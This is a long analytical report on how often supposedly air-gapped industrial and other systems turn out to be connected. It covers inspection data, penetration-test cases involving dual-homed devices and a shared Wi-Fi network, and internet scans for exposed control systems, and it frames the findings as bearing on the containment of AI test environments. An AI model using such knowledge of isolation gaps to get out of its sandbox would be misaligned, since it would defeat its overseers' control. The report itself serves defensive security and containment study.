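# How often isolated computer systems turn out to be connected, and what this means for AI containment

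## What isolation means and how its failure rate can be measured

A computer system is isolated if no data can pass between it and the networks its operator wants to keep it away from. Power companies isolate the computers that run turbines and breakers, election offices isolate machines that count votes, armed forces isolate networks that carry secrets, and AI developers isolate the machines on which they test new models. An intruder, a piece of malware or an AI model that cannot send data across the boundary can do little on the other side. But operators usually believe a system is isolated because nobody there has seen a connection, and they have often been wrong. Measuring how often requires defining terms carefully and deciding what to count.

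### The parts of an industrial network

A water treatment plant might have two networks. Staff use the office network to read email and send out bills. The control network holds the plant's control system, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and chlorine dosers. Engineers also call a control system an industrial control system (ICS) or operational technology (OT). The office network is connected to the internet, and the control network is connected to the office network because managers want production figures.

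The operator can put a firewall on that second line to pass or block traffic according to rules. If the rules block everything, the control network has logical isolation, which means it is isolated by configuration but still physically connected. A software sandbox is also a form of logical isolation.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is a stronger choice. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes the diode's hardware as physically unable to send anything back to the source network. If the diode faces outward, production figures can reach the office but no command can return. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adds, in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, that a configuration mistake cannot restore two-way traffic through a diode, an assurance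 that a firewall does not offer. Data still leaves the plant, so this is less than full isolation, and an operator who wanted to keep secrets in would have to install the diode facing inward.

An operator can also disconnect a system physically, leaving an air gap, which means that no cable or radio link joins it to another network. The older standard definition is looser. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, requires only that the two systems have no physical connection and that any transfer between them be manual, such as by a person carrying a disk across a room. This wording doesn't clearly rule out radio links. As late as 2022, members of an industry forum on web certificates were discussing whether to add "or wirelessly" to it, in a thread that Josefowitz (2022) quotes in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. The disk is a bigger problem, since a system can satisfy Shirey's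 definition and still take in outside data every day. Official usage can be vaguer still. The US Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance*, written for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, counts software barriers as part of "physical" separation. So when an operator reports that a system is air-gapped, it is worth asking how the operator isolated it.

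A dual-homed machine is a computer connected to two networks, in this case the office network and the control network. A likely example is the data historian, the database that stores plant readings, which is connected to both so that managers can look things up. Even a flawless firewall on the main line between the networks will not help, because an intruder who takes over the historian from the office side is already on the control network.

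The historian is a path, meaning any route by which data can cross the supposed boundary, whether or not anyone has used it. Exposure is narrower and means being directly reachable from the public internet. The historian is not an exposure, because an outsider would have to get through the office network first.

Real plants have many more lines than this drawing. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, has published advice on cutting off vital systems in an emergency, using an invented electricity company as its example. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the company does this in five stages: it cuts remote workers' access, then remote access from on site, then all links between control and other systems, then the less important links to neighbouring utilities, and finally isolates the control system completely. *CI Fortify — Advice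 for isolating vital systems* (2026) puts mapping the connections before building any separation, which is sensible because the map is often wrong. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a control network that appears on no diagram but is still part of the network's edge.

### How paths appear

A controls engineer writing in Communications of the ACM describes what happens after a plant disconnects its control system from outside networks. An engineering consultant sends new control logic that fixes a costly fault, a software company issues a patch for the program that displays the manuals, or the laboratory has a better process recipe. The staff need to get these into the system, and they find a way. He concludes that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control, apart from trivial cases such as his home thermostat, and perhaps nuclear reactors. This is a practitioner's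 judgement rather than a count, but such updates are routine enough that we can expect the same thing at almost any site. The routes into isolated systems fall into three groups.

Maintenance links let staff, vendors or contractors service a system remotely, for example through a telephone modem or an encrypted tunnel over the internet (a VPN). Stouffer and colleagues explain that these links are usually installed so that vendors can maintain their own products and engineers can reach distant equipment. Someone other than the installer may later vouch for the plant's isolation without knowing that the link exists. The NCSC points out that on a network with no internal divisions, a contractor who connects to one piece of equipment may be able to reach every other device.

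Removable media are USB drives, discs and laptops that people carry by hand between networks, so there is no cable to find. Operators mostly know that staff use them, which makes it hard to decide how to count the resulting breaches. If malware arrives on a USB drive that the operator permits, it has crossed the boundary by a path the operator knew about but did not expect malware to take.

The third family is misconfiguration, where the boundary exists but its settings let traffic through. For example, someone opens a firewall for a test and forgets to close it, or leaves a default setting unchanged. Stouffer and colleagues note that practice varies considerably on egress, the traffic a system sends to other networks, and they advise operators to make outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. They also describe how staff alter a network over the years for business reasons without checking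 what each change does to security, and replace a simple sensor with one that can connect to the internet by itself. *Preventing unintentional operational technology device exposure* (2025), from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), lists devices that need a public cloud service to work among the reasons once-isolated networks have become connected. Logical isolation, including the sandboxes of AI test environments, consists of settings, so it is inherently open to this kind of failure.

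### Four events and their rates

People who discuss air gaps tend to treat four events as one, though each has its own rate: a path exists, the operator is unaware of it, something crosses it, and harm follows.

An isolation failure occurs when there is a path that the operator believed absent. A crossing is the use of a path by malware, an intruder or an AI model, and it need not do damage. Stouffer and colleagues list the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, where in 2013 an intruder gained remote access to the control system and could read the water level, the temperature and the position of the sluice gate. The intruder could not have moved the gate, because its controls were disconnected for maintenance.

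Unawareness is the hardest of the four to define. A technician who fitted a modem knows about it, but what counts is what the person responsible for the system's isolation believes. It also matters what that person is unaware of. When NCSC-NZ found control devices on the public internet, its analysts judged it "highly likely" that the owners did not know the risk. An owner can know that a device is online without knowing that this is dangerous, which is a different mistake from believing the device is offline.

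The differences are easier to see in an invented country with 1,000 plants. At 700 of them, the operators have deliberately connected the control network. The operators of the other 300 believe their control networks are isolated, but 60 of them are wrong. Three times a year, something crosses one of these 60 unknown connections, and one crossing in ten does harm.

| Event | What to count | Rate |
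|---|---|---|
| A path exists | Plants with a path, among all plants | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| The operator is unaware of it | Plants with an unknown path, among those believed isolated | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Something crosses it | Crossings a year, per plant believed isolated | 3 per 300 (1% a year) |
| Harm follows | Harmful crossings a year, per plant believed isolated | 0.3 per 300 (0.1% a year) |

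Each of the four figures can accurately be called the failure rate of isolation in that country, although the highest is 760 times the lowest.

The failure rate is the share of plants believed isolated that are in fact connected, which here is 60 out of 300, or 20%. Dividing the 60 failures by all 1,000 plants gives only 6%, because the total includes 700 plants that nobody thought isolated. Counting all 760 connected plants as failures gives too high a rate, since most of those connections are deliberate. A survey of the operators of those 760 plants would find that 60 of them, or 8%, did not know about the connection. That figure is easily mistaken for the failure rate, but it is the chance that a connected plant's operator is unaware of the connection. Measuring the failure rate requires a sample of systems believed isolated.

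The 20% is a prevalence, the share of systems that have an isolation failure when someone inspects them. Incidence is the number of new failures, or of crossings, per system per year. The two are connected through the time a failure lasts. If the numbers are steady, with as many failures closing each year as opening, then

prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = incidence × average duration,

where incidence means new failures per sound system per year. Suppose unknown paths last five years on average. A prevalence of 20% then implies an incidence of 5% a year: 12 of the 240 sound plants acquire a path each year, and 12 of the 60 faulty ones lose theirs. Suppose instead that paths last one year. The same 20% now implies an incidence of 25%. An inspector who visits once cannot tell these two countries apart, though the first needs people to look more often and the second needs them to stop making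 so many connections. This is why it matters how long each failure went unnoticed.

A single inspection is also more likely to find long-lived failures than brief ones. A modem that a contractor plugs in for one afternoon a year will almost certainly be absent on inspection day. For systems that exist only for hours, as many AI test environments do, the useful measure is incidence, counted as failures per run.

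### What distorts the counts

None of the evidence on this subject comes from a random sample of systems believed to be isolated. Inspectors go where companies invite them or where someone is already worried. Companies that ask for an inspection may be more careful than others, or they may have had a scare, so it is unclear whether inspections overstate or understate the failure rate. An advantage of inspections is that a person on site can trace cables and ask questions.

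Researchers who scan the internet reach far more systems but learn less about each. A scanner sends a message to an address and records any reply. It gets no reply from a dual-homed historian behind an office firewall, a modem on a telephone line or a USB drive, so a scan measures exposure to the internet and misses most other paths. It also doesn't show whether the owner believed the system was isolated. Scans can also count too much, because some of the devices that reply are decoys set up by security researchers to attract intruders. When the thing sought is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most positive results wrong. *The First Positive* (2022), on screening tests, gives the example of a condition that affects one case in 250,000 and a test that gives a false alarm once in 13,000. Only 4.9% of the positive results are then real. Control systems are a tiny fraction of the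 addresses on the internet, so researchers who scan for them have to remove decoys and misidentified devices before they can rely on the total.

Nobody can compute a failure rate for secret networks from public information. Armed forces and intelligence agencies seldom publish their failures, so only a handful of cases are publicly known, and they do not publish how many networks they checked and found to be properly isolated.

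Undetected failures also go uncounted. Stouffer and colleagues remark that incidents may go unnoticed without proper records of events. This lowers every count of paths and crossings, especially where monitoring is poor, which is also where one would expect more failures. An operator that reports no crossings may have had none, or it may not keep logs.

### The rule of three

A count of zero failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

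If each system fails with probability p, the chance that all n of them are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, the value that brings this chance down to 5% is close to −ln(0.05)/n. The three comes from rounding −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

Say an inspector visits 60 plants whose operators believe them isolated and finds no path at any of them. The upper bound is 3/60, or 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). If the true rate were higher than that, 60 clean visits would be surprising. But 5% is not necessarily the likely rate, since a rate of 2% would also produce 60 clean visits about 30% of the time. With only ten plants, the rule gives 30% and the exact figure is 26%, so the approximation is rough in small samples, where the bound is nearly useless anyway.

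The bound also assumes that the inspector finds every path and that the plants' failures are independent. An inspector who finds only half the paths has in effect inspected 30 plants, so the bound doubles to 10%. If one contractor built all 60 networks from the same template, a single mistake in it would have opened all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The inspector would then learn little more about the contractor's next mistake from 60 visits than from one.

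Using such bounds in further calculations, for instance multiplying a bound on paths by a bound on crossings, compounds their pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. If two stages each have no events in 60 trials, the bound for each is 5% and the product of the bounds is 0.25%. If every value of each rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true product is higher than this is under 1%, not the 5% that a reader would assume. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) similarly warns that this kind of caution can backfire once a decision depends on the result, and recommends using the whole range of plausible values and all the information available.

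The rule also works in reverse. If all n trials show the event, the lower limit on its rate is 1 − 3/n, by the symmetry described in *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023). If an inspector visited 60 plants and found all of them faulty, the lower limit on the prevalence would be 95%, at least among plants like those. The US inspection record is this kind of result, since officials report hundreds of assessments and no separated networks.

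## Site inspections of industrial networks

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the cyber operations centre of the US Department of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee that his department had assessed private companies' networks hundreds of times and had never found the control network separate from the business network. Inspectors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

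### What McGurk told Congress

McGurk testified under oath. *Cybersecurity* (2011), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript of the hearing, matches the version quoted by writers on industrial security almost word for word. He said that "in no case have we ever found" the two networks separated, and he named both SCADA systems, which supervise equipment spread over a wide area, and the energy management systems that run power grids.

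McGurk made the remark in passing while answering a question from the chairman, Jason Chaffetz, about what the government could do about attacks from other countries. He was explaining that much industrial equipment is 10 to 30 years old and can't take new security software, so its owners have to isolate it or manage the risk of running it connected. Chaffetz replied that this didn't give him much confidence and moved on, and nobody asked how many of the operators had thought their networks were separate.

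"Hundreds" must mean at least 200. If all 200 control networks had a connection, the rule of three puts the lower limit on the share of connected networks at 1 − 3/200, or 98.5%. With 500 assessments the lower limit would be 99.4%, so the lack of an exact total from McGurk hardly matters. The only firm count he gave was 75 assessments over the previous year, which alone would put the lower limit at 96%.

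The 1.5% bound accounts for chance variation among plants like those the department visited, but not for how those plants came to be visited. McGurk said that the assessments were completely voluntary and that industry requested them, sometimes after an intrusion. A company that has carefully isolated its control network has less reason to request one. Suppose that a tenth of all American plants were truly isolated, but each was only a tenth as likely as other plants to ask for an assessment. Isolated plants would then make up about 1% of those assessed, and there would be about an 11% chance of finding none in 200 visits. McGurk's record is therefore compatible with well over 1.5% of American plants being isolated.

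He also didn't define "separated" or say how many of the connections ran through a firewall. A plant whose firewall passed only one stream of production figures to the office presumably counted as connected, as did a plant with no firewall.

The average of 11 may not describe a typical site either. Across 200 sites, it would mean 2,200 connections. If eight sites had 250 each, the other 192 would average about one. This is an extreme case, but McGurk gave only the mean and the maximum, which don't rule it out.

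### Byres's argument and the replies to it

Eric Byres is the controls engineer whose column in Communications of the ACM described how updates get into a disconnected plant. He quotes McGurk to support a broader claim, that air gaps can't last in any ordinary plant. Byres had already argued this in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* (2011), on the website of Tofino Security. Tofino sold firewalls for control systems, so it stood to gain if operators gave up on air gaps.

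Plants also need new antivirus signatures and vendor support, Byres writes. If there is no cable, an engineer will bring the files in on a USB drive, a laptop or a CD, or will set up a modem. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, spread on USB drives, and the Slammer worm reached several control systems over serial lines and modems. Byres concludes that cutting the network connection "simply spawns new pathways" that are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. He thinks operators should accept that a connection exists and defend it.

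Byres also points out that Siemens once advised customers to protect a vulnerable controller with an air gap, then removed the advice from all its advisories a few months later. He found no air gap in the security manuals of Siemens or Rockwell, and he challenged readers to find one in any major vendor's engineering guide.

He makes two exceptions, for trivial systems and very high-risk ones, and only the second matters here. He writes only that he is "led to believe" that nuclear reactor controls are truly air-gapped, which can be checked against the record of nuclear plants.

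The best reply came from Paul Ferguson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, whom Byres had quoted as a supporter of air gaps. In the comments under the article, Ferguson wrote that physical isolation doesn't give complete security but removes most of the threats. He added that many businesses cannot or will not separate their networks, but "saying it cannot be done is disingenuous". He also conceded that air gaps are often unworkable in practice, which Byres took as a change of mind. But his point about threats still holds. An intruder with a live network connection can keep trying and adjust to what he sees. Malware on a USB drive gets in only when someone carries it in, and then it has to work without further instructions. So if a plant replaces its network cable with a monthly USB delivery, malware can still get in, but it should do so less often.

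Another commenter called the argument a straw man. He wrote that people who build air-gapped networks treat them as one layer of defence among several, and reserve them for material so sensitive that few security professionals ever see such a network. His objection to the sampling is fair. If the best-isolated networks don't hire outside consultants, then consultants who have never seen an air gap can speak only for their clients' networks. The objection is stronger for networks that hold secrets than for water plants and factories, which do hire consultants.

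Byres convincingly explains why data has to enter a plant. His argument is weaker evidence of isolation failures, because an engineer who carries in a USB drive does so knowingly.

### The Dragos figures

Dragos, an American company that sells monitoring software and security services to industrial operators, publishes yearly figures from its work for clients, the longest public series of this kind. The company has a commercial interest in the results, since an undocumented connection is a good reason to buy its software, and the figures cover only firms willing to pay for help. The percentages below are listed by the year Dragos did the work.

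| Year | External connections | What the figure for external connections counts | Weak segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | Routable connections into control networks believed air-gapped | 71% |
| 2020 | 33% | The same | 88% |
| 2021 | 70% | Organisations with connections from equipment makers, office networks or the internet | 77% |
| 2022 | 53% | Engagements that found undocumented or uncontrolled connections | 50% |
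| 2023 | 20% | Engagement reports with findings on externally facing networks | 28% |
| 2025 | 53% | Service reports that identified internet-facing systems | 81% |

The definition behind the second column changes almost every year, although Dragos' *ICS/OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2022* charts the column's first four values as one series. The 2019 and 2020 values cover only networks that somebody believed were air-gapped, according to the chart in Dragos' *ICS Cybersecurity Year in Review 2020* (2021). The 2021 value covers every organisation that Dragos worked with, including those that had connected their networks on purpose. Dragos described it as more than double the 2020 figure and later attributed the rise to demand for remote access during the pandemic, but at least part of the rise may come from the change in what Dragos counted.

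The figures in the last column are no steadier. "Weak segmentation" covers porous firewall rules and links that bypass the boundary, but also flat networks, where the only division is the firewall between the office and the plant. A plant can therefore be counted even if its operator knows about every connection. Dragos (2024) listed the lack of a buffer zone and poorly placed historians among the problems behind the 28% for 2023. Markus Mueller, a consultant at the company, told Plant Services' *Ransomware attacks are on the rise for industry* that the company had analyzed its engagement data in more depth for the 2023 edition than for the previous one. In the newest edition, released in February, the figure is 81% (Dragos, 2026). These swings are more likely to reflect a change in clients or in the method of counting than a large improvement in industrial networks by 2023 and a sharp decline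 within the next two years.

The 2022 edition describes its method in the most detail, and its percentages are far from a rate per plant. Each entry in the data is one engagement, which often covers several sites. If every engagement covered three sites and links occurred independently at 22% of sites, 53% of engagements would produce a finding. The data also includes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack and nobody checks for connections, and these would lower the percentage. The phrase "undocumented or uncontrolled" combines two problems, because an operator may know about a modem that nobody monitors.

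The differences between industries are more informative. In 2022 Dragos reported such connections in 38% of its engagements with electricity companies but in 75% of those involving renewable energy, where sites have few or no staff and depend on remote access. In oil and gas the figure fell from 77% to 31% in a year. Dragos links this to new federal rules, introduced after the ransomware attack on the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline, that require companies to identify their external connections. Among water utilities, weak segmentation fell from 100% to 25% while external connections rose from 75% to 83%. Dragos attributes the fall to improvements made after an attack on the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, but swings of this size in opposite directions could also come from a handful of clients.

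Pipeline inspections come closest to sampling a known population. Dragos reviewed at least 20% of the operators that the federal pipeline rules covered in 2022. Many could monitor traffic at the control centre but had little idea what was happening at remote terminals and pump stations. When Dragos recorded network traffic at these remote sites, it found unknown or uncontrolled external connections 30% of the time.

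Dragos also measured ordinary traffic at customers that use its monitoring service. Over 90 days, the average customer had 482 pairs of machines communicating through remote desktop software, which lets a person operate one computer from another. About 32 of these pairs (6.6%) connected the office network directly to the control network. Many pairs can share one cable, so this number isn't comparable with McGurk's 11 connections, but it suggests that people at these companies connect across the boundary daily.

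The newest figures have the same limits as the older ones. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports serious remote-access findings in 49% of the company's service reports for 2025 and internet-facing systems in 53%. It also reports serious deficiencies in network monitoring in 46% of architecture reviews. But Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which announced the same edition, gives 46% as the share of assessments that found adequate monitoring. One of the two must be wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on any single percentage in the series.

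### Plants that believed they were isolated

Most of these figures are weakened by the fact that many of the inspected plants never claimed to be isolated. The manuals Byres searched are evidence of this. An operator who follows a manufacturer's standard design knowingly connects the control network to the office through firewalls. If all of McGurk's operators had built their networks this way, his hundreds of assessments would contain no isolation failures.

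His statement still implies that every operator in the group who believed their control network was separate was wrong, but we don't know how many believed this. If 20 of 200 did, we could be 95% confident that at least 86% of similar operators who believe it are wrong. If only five did, that lower limit would drop to 55%. This assumes that McGurk and the operators meant the same thing by "separated", and they may not have.

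The Dragos figures for 2019 and 2020 come closest to measuring the failure rate, because they cover only control networks believed to be air-gapped. Dragos found an external connection in all of the networks it examined in 2019 and in a third of those in 2020, but it did not publish how many it examined. If it examined three in 2020 and found a connection in one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. If it found connections in ten out of thirty, the interval is 17% to 53%.

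The meaning of the percentages is also somewhat uncertain. Dragos originally reported the 100% for 2019 as the share of all organisations with routable connections into their operations, and didn't mention air gaps. *2020 ICS Cybersecurity Year in Review*, a summary on Dragos' website, reports that 100% of external connections in 2020 led to environments believed to be air-gapped. This is a different claim from the 33% in the full edition. The full edition is probably more reliable, since its text also describes a drop of two-thirds.

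One client counted in the 2020 figure ran a gas transmission network and believed it was air-gapped. Dragos found two external connections that bypassed the client's security design and ended deep inside the transmission systems. Somebody had installed them to monitor the quality and heating value of the gas and to check that deliveries met demand. The small controllers that sent out this data communicated directly with the controllers that ran the process, some of which could reach the safety systems, so an intruder who came in through the gas-quality link might have reached them too. Some people must have known about the connections, since they had an obvious commercial purpose, but the people who said the network was air-gapped did not.

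Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, report something similar without giving numbers. In *The reality of OT segregation*, Milne (2022), writing for the testing firm Pen Test Partners, says that clients often describe their office and control networks as "totally separated", but that the firm has tested very few sites where this was true. These clients are the right group to study because they claim separation. But Milne adds that clients use words like "segregated" loosely, even within one department, and may mean only that there is a firewall at the edge, so some of the sites that the firm found were not totally separated would still have met their owner's definition.

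Milne also describes how separation breaks down. Engineers change a setting to get a broken system running again and forget to change it back, or they bypass a control to avoid walking down several flights of stairs. One device that the firm tested for a utility had an undisclosed back door. The manufacturer denied that it was a back door but later fixed it.

### Two assessments in detail

In *Fully segregated networks* (Milne, 2025), the same tester describes an assessment at an energy company's site where the drawings looked good. Firewalls divided the plant into a gateway for remote access, a buffer network, a process network, a network of field devices and a safety network. The firewalls let through only the traffic that the business needed, and the testers found them securely configured. The testers still got past them by using dual-homed devices.

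The testers began in the buffer network, where they found a time server, a machine that gets the exact time from GPS satellites and passes it to other computers. It still had its factory password, and a second network card connected it to the field devices. The client used a remote login service to maintain the server and meant it to be available only from the buffer network. But the server's outdated software could only turn the service on for all network cards or none, so the login was also open on the field side, which the client did not know. After logging in, the testers could send traffic through the server in either direction without passing through a firewall.

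In the process network, the testers found controllers with the same kind of fault. The controllers accepted remote logins over telnet, an old protocol that sends passwords unencrypted, and the testers read the password off the network. Many devices shared this password, which was based on the name of the vendor's own software. The controllers also had second network cards leading to the field devices, and the telnet service ran on both sides. Neither the client nor the manufacturer knew this. When the client reported it, the manufacturer first denied that it was possible, then ran its own tests, confirmed the problem and wrote a fix.

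The most serious finding involved equipment that belonged to outside vendors. Several vendors had their own systems on the site, each with its own remote access. The client meant to keep these systems separate from the process controls, but several included a device with a second network card on the field network. An attacker who broke into one of these vendors could therefore have entered through its maintenance link, crossed to the field devices, and continued through a controller into the process network or through the time server into the buffer network. From the buffer network, the attacker could have gone through an unpatched engineering computer to the safety system, which responds to dangerous conditions at the plant.

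The connection was only partly unknown. The second network card was part of the device's design, and an engineer could have seen it by looking at the back of the machine. But the client and the manufacturer had missed that the login service accepted connections on both cards. Milne doesn't report how long it had done so. The client scheduled the manufacturer's fix for all its affected facilities, so this was a common-cause failure, in which one default in one product had opened the same path at several places.

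The second case arose from the way the network was set up, not from a fault in a product. In *One SSID To Rule Them All*, Thom (2026) describes listening to traffic in a plant's control room with a colleague from Pen Test Partners and noticing laptops and phones on a network that should have held only control equipment. The engineers had asked their IT provider for office and internet access in the control room. The control network already had a route out to some online services, so the provider had apparently used that route and given the control room's Wi-Fi the same name as the office Wi-Fi. Phones and laptops switch automatically between access points that share a name, so when office staff walked over to see how the assessment was going, their devices joined the control network.

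A path like this opens and closes as people come and go, so an inspector who visited when it was closed could easily have missed it. It was also risky. Thom thought that even common malware scanning the network from an infected laptop might have crashed the control devices.

Giving each network its own Wi-Fi name would have fixed the immediate fault. The testers first asked why the control room needed the internet, and learned that operators wanted to check upcoming orders, watch the security cameras and read their email, which some were already doing on the control-room computers. The testers recommended separate devices and a separate connection for this. Without that separate setup, Thom expected the staff to find another workaround, much as Byres had predicted engineers would if they lost their cable.

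## Internet-wide scans for exposed control systems

In early 2026 anyone with an internet connection could reach about 134,000 hosts running control-system software, according to Censys (2026), an American company that scans the whole internet. A host is whatever answers at one internet address. Unlike inspectors, who see only the plants that invite them, a scanner can try every public address in the world. Scans measure only exposure, and different scanners' totals differ by a factor of nearly four, largely because they count different things.

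### How a scan finds a control system

Nearly all scans cover IPv4, the older form of internet address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Each address has 65,536 ports, which are numbers a computer uses to direct each message to the right program. Control systems have customary ports. Controllers that use Modbus, a 1979 protocol for reading and setting values in industrial equipment, usually listen on port 502, and Siemens controllers, which use a protocol called S7, listen on port 102.

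A scan begins with a short request to one port at every address. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, ran weekly scans for seven months to find machines that use OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol with built-in security. A program called ZMap found the addresses that accepted a connection on OPC UA's port. Any program can use any port, so a second program sent each of these addresses an OPC UA greeting and waited for a valid reply. Only about one address in 2,000 replied correctly. The scans found between 1,761 and 2,069 OPC UA systems, which implies that about four million addresses had the port open for some other reason. Even among the systems found in the last scan, 42% only provided the locations of other OPC UA servers.

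Scans that check only for open ports, and not whether each address completes an exchange in the control protocol, can greatly overcount control systems. *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* (Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2020) compared the two measures in data from Censys. Port 502, which Modbus uses, was open at 8.4 million addresses, but only 126,984 of them completed a Modbus exchange. For S7, the figures were 7.2 million and 24,946. The difference was small for BACnet, a protocol for heating and lighting in buildings, where 31,154 of 31,735 addresses completed the exchange. Nawrocki and colleagues think this is because ordinary software tends to use low port numbers, and BACnet uses a high one.

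Once a device replies, the scanner can request identifying details. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found that only about a fifth of exposed Modbus devices returned their maker or model. Factory controllers were common among those that did, but so were charge controllers for solar panels. Many of the devices a scan finds may therefore be equipment that nobody thought of isolating.

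### Decoys

Some of the controllers that reply to scans are decoys, called honeypots. Dodson, Vingaard and Beresford (2020) ran 120 realistic honeypots in 22 countries for 13 months and recorded 80,000 interactions, only nine of which made malicious use of an industrial protocol. A decoy good enough to deceive an intruder will also answer a scanner correctly, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that a controller is fake.

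Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, looked for signs of decoys in Censys's raw data on 17 industrial protocols. Some decoys can be recognised by their default settings. Conpot, a free honeypot program, reports that it belongs to the "Mouser Factory" unless its user changes the name. They also suspected any host on a cloud or hosting company's network, since real controllers are rarely in rented data-centre space, and any host with more than 30 open ports, since real controllers offer few services. In April 2024 they found 139,876 hosts and suspected that 20,342 of them (15%) were decoys. By January 2025 the share was about 25%.

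Decoys made up 8% of the apparently exposed systems using Modbus but 48% of those using DNP3, a protocol that electricity and water companies use. A count of exposed DNP3 equipment that included decoys would therefore be almost double the real number.

Mladenov and colleagues tested their method on two honeypots with default settings, and it caught both. They also identified 1,612 fake fuel-tank gauges by a known flaw, and the network and port tests alone would have caught 99.8% of them. These results are encouraging, but the decoys were easy to recognise. The method would mistake a carefully built decoy for a real system if it were on a company's own network and had a single open port. It could also class a real controller as a decoy if a company routed the controller's traffic through a cloud provider.

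Other researchers examine the packets themselves. Each packet carries a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at every router. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) reports that many honeypots fail to imitate the values that real controllers send. Cordeiro and Vasilomanolakis (2025), in *Towards agnostic Operational Technology (OT) honeypot fingerprinting*, combined this counter with the amount of data a machine offers to receive at once. Many older controllers can't offer more than 65,535 bytes, while the honeypots they tested on a modern Linux computer offered about 408,000. They scanned some 6 million addresses with a suitable port open and flagged 6,591 of them, or 0.1%, as honeypots. Most of the 6 million were presumably not control systems, so this percentage can't be used to estimate how many apparent controllers are fake.

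### From 10,000 devices to 134,000 hosts

The first large counts relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In 2011 Éireann Leverett, a master's student at Cambridge, used it to find more than 10,000 exposed industrial devices. Project SHINE, run by two American engineers, reported over two million by 2014, but its count also included medical devices, building heating and the converters that connect old serial equipment to a network. In 2016 Mirian and colleagues ran their own internet-wide scan for five industrial protocols and found more than 65,000 systems. The numbers grew by up to 20% in four months.

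Today's totals are about twice Mirian's, but they cover at least three times as many protocols, so it isn't clear how much exposure has grown. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) provide better evidence. They followed more than 10,000 devices for four years and found that the number of connected devices was growing and that the devices stayed connected and unpatched. These exposures evidently last for years, so even a low rate of new ones could leave a large share of systems exposed at any given time.

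Censys counted 134,000 hosts in 2026, about 4% more than the 129,000 it found in 2024. In August 2026 it inspected the hosts further and removed some that were probably not real control systems. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives a larger number for 2024 because it counts services, and one host can run several. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported the 145,000 as "systems". Comparing that figure with the 2026 host count would wrongly suggest a fall of 8%.

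Even the 4% may not be a real change. The total that Mladenov and colleagues found in Censys's data rose 7%, from 140,000 in April 2024 to about 150,000 in January 2025. But the share of suspected decoys also rose. Going by these rounded figures, the number of apparently real devices fell from 119,500 to about 112,000, although the researchers describe it as rising throughout the year. A 4% difference between two years is too small to interpret when the share of decoys changes this quickly.

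Regional changes are somewhat more convincing. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, with France, Italy and Belgium accounting for about 85% of the decline. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, also recorded a drop in Belgium in its own scans. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, reports that exposed Modbus addresses there fell by 42% during 2025 and those using KNX, a protocol for smart buildings, fell by half, while those using BACnet rose by 80%.

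Bitsight's worldwide total is higher than Censys's. For most of 2025 it found about 170,000 addresses a month when it counted 13 protocols, and about 180,000 when it counted 15. Bitsight counts the different addresses it sees in a month, and many control systems change address, so one system can be counted more than once. Mladenov and colleagues found that only about two thirds of the apparently real devices they saw in January 2024 were at the same address in April. The number of devices on each network had hardly changed, so the internet providers had probably given the rest new addresses.

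Changing addresses could explain the whole 27% gap between Bitsight's 170,000 and Censys's 134,000. If addresses changed at a steady pace, about 10% would change each month, and a month's list would be about 10% longer than one day's. But if just 1% of devices got a new address every day, each of them would appear 30 times in a 30-day month, and the list would be 29% longer. The two companies also count different protocols, so the totals don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

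About 70% of the hosts that Censys finds are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has been stable for two and a half years. Many are probably in pump houses, substations and well sites where a mobile modem is the easiest connection. A few carriers account for much of the total. In the data that Mladenov and colleagues used, Cellco Partnership, which trades as Verizon Wireless, carried 9.9% of the apparently real devices worldwide. The public register lists a mobile IP address under the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller often can't tell whose it is.

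Owners may also fail to find their own exposed devices. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were getting into exposed controllers and locking out their operators, which had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Censys reports that CISA singled out mobile modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors, which may be undocumented and which routine scans may miss. A utility that scans only the addresses registered to it will not find a modem on a phone company's network.

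Exposure of AI software is growing much faster than that of control systems. Censys searched for 43 AI tools and found them open to the internet at more than 294,000 addresses in 2026, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier. Most of these systems were probably never meant to be isolated.

### How far the scanners disagree

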